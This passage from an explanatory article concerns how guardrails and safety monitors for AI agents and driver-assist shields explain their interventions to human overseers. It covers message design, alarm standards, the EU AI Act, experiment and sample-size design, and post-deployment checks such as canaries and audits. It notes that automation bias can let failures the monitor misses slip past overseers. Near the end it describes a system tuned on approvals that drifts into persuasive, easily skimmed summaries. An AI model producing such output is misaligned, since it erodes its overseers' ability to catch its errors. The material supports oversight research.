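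Together, the results suggest that an explanation helps most when it states a specific fact relevant to the likely error and the overseer can check that fact independently in the time available. "Twelve of these files have no other copy" meets these conditions for someone reviewing a deletion, but "Risk 6.9%, limit 5%" doesn't for a driver.

An experiment could test whether it is enough for explanations to make checking easier, or whether it matters more that they name the files at risk. Reviewers of a file-handling agent would see the same blocked and permitted deletions with different messages. The messages would vary in whether they link to the evidence and whether they name the files at risk or harmless ones. If easier checking is enough, the links should help reviewers catch more harmful deletions even when the message names harmless files. If naming the files at risk matters more, the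 links should help only when the message names them, and a link to harmless files might make reviewers more confident even though they miss the same deletions.

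## Writing the message and testing it on overseers

A shield has just braked for an object four metres ahead of the car. Its designers could show the driver any of these messages:

1. **Verdict only:** "Automatic braking."
2. **Verdict, rule and evidence:** "Automatic braking to avoid a collision. Object 4 m ahead, minimum 5 m."
3. **Verdict, evidence, assumption, chance of a false alarm and a check:** "Automatic braking to avoid a collision. Camera detects object 4 m ahead, minimum on a dry road 5 m. About 1 in 3 of these alerts is false. Is there something solid in your lane?"

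### What each part is for

The verdict alone adds little, because the driver can already feel the car braking. The rule and the evidence let the driver compare the shield's reason with what is on the road. "Object 4 m ahead" is specific enough to check, so a driver who sees only a plastic bag can tell that the message is wrong. The third message also identifies the camera as the source, which is useful when the lens is dirty or the sun is low.

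The dry-road assumption is the only part of the message about when the shield does not intervene. It lets the driver know that the shield may brake too late in the rain.

Engineers have to estimate the chance of a false alarm by counting past ones. If they review the video of 300 similar alerts and find nothing solid on the road in 100 of them, they can write "about 1 in 3" in the message. A low figure could backfire. In the chemical plant experiments, people often obeyed reliable alarms without checking them, so "1 in 20 is false" might discourage overseers from looking at the road.

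The closing question directs the driver to evidence that the camera software can't distort.

### What to leave out when seconds count

The third message takes nearly nine seconds to read at about four words a second, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 120 metres in that time. A driver can use "Braking: object ahead" at most, ideally with a mark on the windscreen showing where the object is. The dry-road assumption and the false-alarm rate stay much the same from one alert to the next, so the driver can learn them before the trip.

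The researcher whose agent wants to delete a folder has minutes, and can use a fuller message:

"This action was blocked because it would permanently delete 2,140 files. 12 of them have no other copy on this laptop or the backup drive. Cloud storage was not searched. You can open the list."

The note about cloud storage shows where the guardrail is most likely to be wrong. For decisions like this one, designers can also have the overseer record their own view before seeing the verdict. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because people who see a system's recommendation first are more likely to agree with it. Auditors can also compare the recorded view with the final decision.

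Whatever designers leave off the display should still be available somewhere. In the experiment behind the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000), reactor operators wanted the software to hide less important alarms, but not to delete them. They used the hidden alarms to confirm what had happened. For the braking car, a useful log entry would contain:

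- the sensor readings and the action that the agent proposed
- the risk of each action, the risk threshold and the permitted actions
- the versions of the rule, the world model and the software
- the message on the display, the driver's response and the time it took
- what happened next

Engineers can use the readings, settings and versions to rerun the shield and test whether its explanation was faithful. They need the message and the response to find out whether one wording works better than another.

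### What alarm standards require

Chemical plants and refineries have long experience of badly designed alarms. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), reports that operators at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the 1994 explosion. Under HSE's principles, every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out.

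The international standard for such plants is IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (IEC, 2022). It defines the main job of an alarm system as notifying operators of abnormal conditions and supporting their response. The standard covers an alarm's whole life. Engineers document why each alarm exists, set its limit and priority, and remove unnecessary alarms. Once the plant is running, they test, monitor and audit the system and keep a history of its alarms.

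EEMUA's industry guide *Alarm Systems* (EEMUA 191), now in its fourth edition (2024), covers the design of individual alarms. Its 1999 edition lists eight qualities of a good alarm: relevant, unique, timely, prioritised, understandable, diagnostic, advisory and focusing. A diagnostic alarm identifies the problem, and an advisory one indicates what to do. "Automatic braking" does neither. The second message is diagnostic, and the third is also advisory because it prompts the driver to look at the lane. The list doesn't include the monitor's assumptions or the chance that the alarm is false, so a clear and timely message could have most of these qualities and still leave the driver overconfident.

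These documents are for process plants, where the operator usually has to act on an alarm. A shield has already acted, so its designers have to decide what the user's defined response is. The driver of the braking car can release the brake or leave it on. If a shield only nudges the steering by a few centimetres, the driver has nothing to do, and by HSE's principle the intervention should be logged but not displayed. Applying that principle strictly would remove many messages.

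### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act concerns human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
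- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

None of this applies yet. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The EU set these dates in 2026 when it postponed the rules, partly because the technical standards weren't ready, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, so designers have no harmonised standard for human oversight to follow.

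Article 14's oversight requirements wouldn't apply directly to the braking shield, even after 2028. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, cars and other products in Section B of Annex I remain under their own safety legislation. A guardrail on a researcher's laptop probably isn't in the high-risk category, but an agent that ranks job applicants would be.

Article 14 describes what overseers must be able to do but doesn't set a share of failures they must catch. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, examines why the clause on awareness of automation bias is difficult to enforce and argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects two causes of the bias, design and context. A provider could warn overseers about automation bias and then give them a display that encourages it. An experiment that counts the failures people catch would be much better evidence of effective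 oversight than a document stating that the system explains itself.

### Three groups and four kinds of case

A good test compares three groups of overseers who work with the same monitor. One group gets only the verdict, one gets the real explanation, and one gets a text of the same length as the explanation that carries no information. For the second braking message, which has 13 words, this text could be "Automatic braking by the safety system. The system has assessed the driving situation."

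The filler text is necessary because any text takes time to read and may make a monitor look competent. If the filler raises confidence as much as the real explanation does, people are responding to the presence of a reason and not to its content. If people who read the filler also catch as many failures as people who read the real explanation, the explanation's content isn't helping people catch failures.

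Apart from the explanation, the messages being compared should be identical. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's researchers reviewed earlier alarm studies, they found that many had changed several features at once, so nobody could tell which change had made the difference. Their own experiment varied the features separately and included no deliberately poor design. The verdict-only message should likewise be as clear and well placed as the others, or the test will overstate the benefit of explaining.

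Participants should be randomly assigned to one condition and stay in it. Someone who has read 50 competent explanations may have stopped watching the road, and would carry that habit into the verdict-only condition.

Each participant needs to meet all four kinds of case, in a simulator if the hazards are physical:

| Case | What happens | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| True alarm | The shield brakes for a concrete block | Leave the brake on |
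| False alarm | The shield brakes for a plastic bag | Release the brake |
| Miss | The camera overlooks a concrete block | Brake |
| Correct silence | The road is clear | Carry on |

The misses should come after enough explained alarms for the participant to have formed an opinion of the monitor. Grouping them in a separate block would give away that something was wrong. Their frequency has to be a compromise, because at realistic rates a participant might work for weeks without meeting one, but people who meet a hazard every minute become unusually watchful. Long, mostly uneventful sessions with a few misses each are probably the best researchers can do.

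They also have to decide beforehand which cases are hazards. This is easy in a driving simulator. With a guardrail, reasonable reviewers disagree about risk, so it is safer to use only clear cases, such as deleting the only copy of a set of measurements.

### What to measure

The main outcome is the number of failures people caught, counted separately for those the monitor flagged and those it missed. Researchers should also record how many false alarms people dismissed, how long they took, and how confident they were when wrong. They need to count needless interventions when the monitor was correctly silent, because a driver who brakes constantly would be credited with catching every miss.

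If an explanation prevents only the errors people were already unsure about, their average confidence in the remaining errors rises even though nobody has become more confident. Researchers can avoid this by also counting confident errors as a share of all hazards. Asking people how confident they are can itself prompt them to check, so when the monitor is silent, the question should come at the end of a stretch of driving, after the chance to catch a missed hazard has passed.

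Dissanayake and colleagues logged their programmers' actions and tracked their gaze, and these records help explain the errors. Some of those who missed silent defects ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect, and others had the evidence and misread it. A message that names the right place to look might help those who ran only generic checks, but it wouldn't help those who misread the evidence. *The Psychology Behind Alarm Response*, from the consultancy Human Reliability, similarly separates noticing an alarm, diagnosing its cause, choosing a response and carrying it out. It warns that statistics such as the number of alarms per hour reveal little about which step gives operators difficulty.

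Ratings of trust or satisfaction can't replace these measures. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's experiment, six two-person crews of professional operators each handled 16 simulated incidents, using eight versions of an alarm system. The operators clearly preferred some versions, but their performance hardly differed from one version to another. The researchers concluded that all the versions were good and that the crews had adapted how they gathered information. Each version had only 12 runs, so the experiment could also have missed a real difference. Either way, a designer who chose the operators' favourite would have had no evidence that it made the plant safer.

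Better messages might even get lower ratings. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users like systems less when the design reduces overreliance. Ratings are still useful for finding confusing wording.

### A result that looks better than it is

Suppose that a monitor raises alarms and the overseer decides whether to stop the agent. Two groups of overseers each face 100 true alarms, 100 false alarms and 50 misses, with these invented results:

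| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms acted on (of 100) | 80 | 90 |
| False alarms acted on (of 100) | 60 | 30 |
| Misses spotted (of 50) | 20 | 12 |
| Failures caught (of 150) | 100 | 102 |

The explanations raise the number of alarms that overseers judge correctly from 120 of 200 (80 true and 40 false) to 160. But overseers catch only two more failures, 102 instead of 100, because they spot eight fewer of the failures that the monitor missed. An experiment that tested only alarms would have shown accuracy rising from 60% to 80% and no drawback.

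Whether such explanations are worth having depends on how many hazards the monitor misses. They raise detection by 10 percentage points when there is an alarm and lower it by 16 when there isn't. If the overseers responded in the same way to better and worse monitors, the results would be:

| Share of hazards the monitor misses | Failures caught without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
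| 5% | 78% | 87% |
| 33% (as in the experiment) | 67% | 68% |
| 50% | 60% | 57% |

The break-even point is 10 / (10 + 16), or about 38%. So the same explanations could clearly help with a good monitor and do harm with a poor one. The calculation treats every failure as equally serious. If the hazards a monitor misses tend to be the worst ones, the break-even point is lower. On the other hand, preventing the 30 needless stops also has some value.

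### How many decisions a test needs

Suppose that researchers want to tell a detection rate of 60% from one of 75%. A common formula for the number of decisions per group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which finds a difference only 5% of the time when none exists. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. With 0.60 and 0.75:

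n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.1875) / 0.0225 ≈ 149

Each group therefore has to make about 150 decisions about hazards. Decisions about false alarms or clear roads don't count towards this number.

By this standard, the invented experiment is too small. The fall from 20 to 12 misses spotted could fairly easily be chance (p ≈ 0.09), and reliably distinguishing 40% from 24% would take about 130 misses per group, not 50. Measuring the difference in total failures caught directly is impractical, because distinguishing 66.7% from 68% would take over 19,000 hazards per group. Researchers learn more by measuring alarms and misses separately and then combining the rates, as in the second table.

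The formula also assumes that the decisions are independent, and decisions by the same person aren't. A careless participant may overlook ten misses in a row, which is closer to one piece of information than to ten. To correct for this, researchers multiply the number of decisions by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In this formula, m is the number of decisions per person. The correlation ρ is 0 if a person's decisions are no more alike than those of strangers, and 1 if they are all the same. With a modest ρ of 0.1, the 149 decisions become:

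| Decisions per person | Decisions per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 149 | 149 |
| 10 | 283 | 29 |
| 30 | 581 | 20 |

Tripling the decisions per person from 10 to 30 reduces the number of people needed in each group by only nine, and it tires the participants. With three groups, researchers should also name the most important comparison in advance, presumably the real explanation against the filler. Otherwise, making several comparisons gives them several chances to find a difference by luck.

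### Checks after deployment

An experiment lasts hours, but an overseer may work with a monitor for years and become less attentive. Three kinds of check can continue during normal work.

**Planted failures** are errors that an organization inserts to see whether overseers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues call them canaries and suggest that missed ones could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining for the overseer. For a guardrail, a canary could be a proposal to delete dummy files that look irreplaceable. Nobody should plant a hazard on a real road, so drivers would need occasional simulator sessions. Some canaries must not set off an alarm, because otherwise they test only how people respond to alarms.

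Canary results give only a rough estimate of one person's detection rate. An overseer who catches 14 of 20 canaries has a detection rate of 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to evaluate staff. Overseers who know that their results affect their evaluation may start looking for typical canaries instead of real failures.

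**Audits of unflagged cases** look for failures that both the monitor and the overseer missed. An auditor checks a random sample of unflagged steps without seeing the monitor's verdicts, and with better evidence or more time than the overseer had. If the auditor finds no failure in *n* steps, the true failure rate among unflagged steps is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For example, 300 steps without a failure put the rate below about 1%. The monitor in the earlier example overlooked a hazard about once in every 20,000 steps, so an auditor would need 60,000 steps without a failure to show that a new version does better. It makes sense to audit more heavily where misses are likely, such as at night, and to keep a smaller random sample to catch misses with causes that nobody has thought of.

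**Override records** show how often overseers reject the monitor's decisions, and why, but they are hard to interpret by themselves. If a driver releases the brake and nothing happens, the alarm may still have been correct, since an action with a 6.9% risk of a crash ends safely about 93% of the time. A falling rate of overrides could mean that the monitor has improved or that people have stopped questioning it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest also tracking how long reviews take and whether people ask for more information when the stakes rise. Canaries also help, because if overrides fall while people catch as many canaries as before, the monitor has probably improved, but if people also catch fewer canaries, they are probably paying less attention.

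Designers shouldn't use override records to tune message wording for acceptance. Mitchell and colleagues describe how a system that learns from tired reviewers' approvals can start producing confident, easily skimmed summaries. Choosing messages because drivers rarely override them could similarly make the messages more persuasive, even when the object ahead is a plastic bag.
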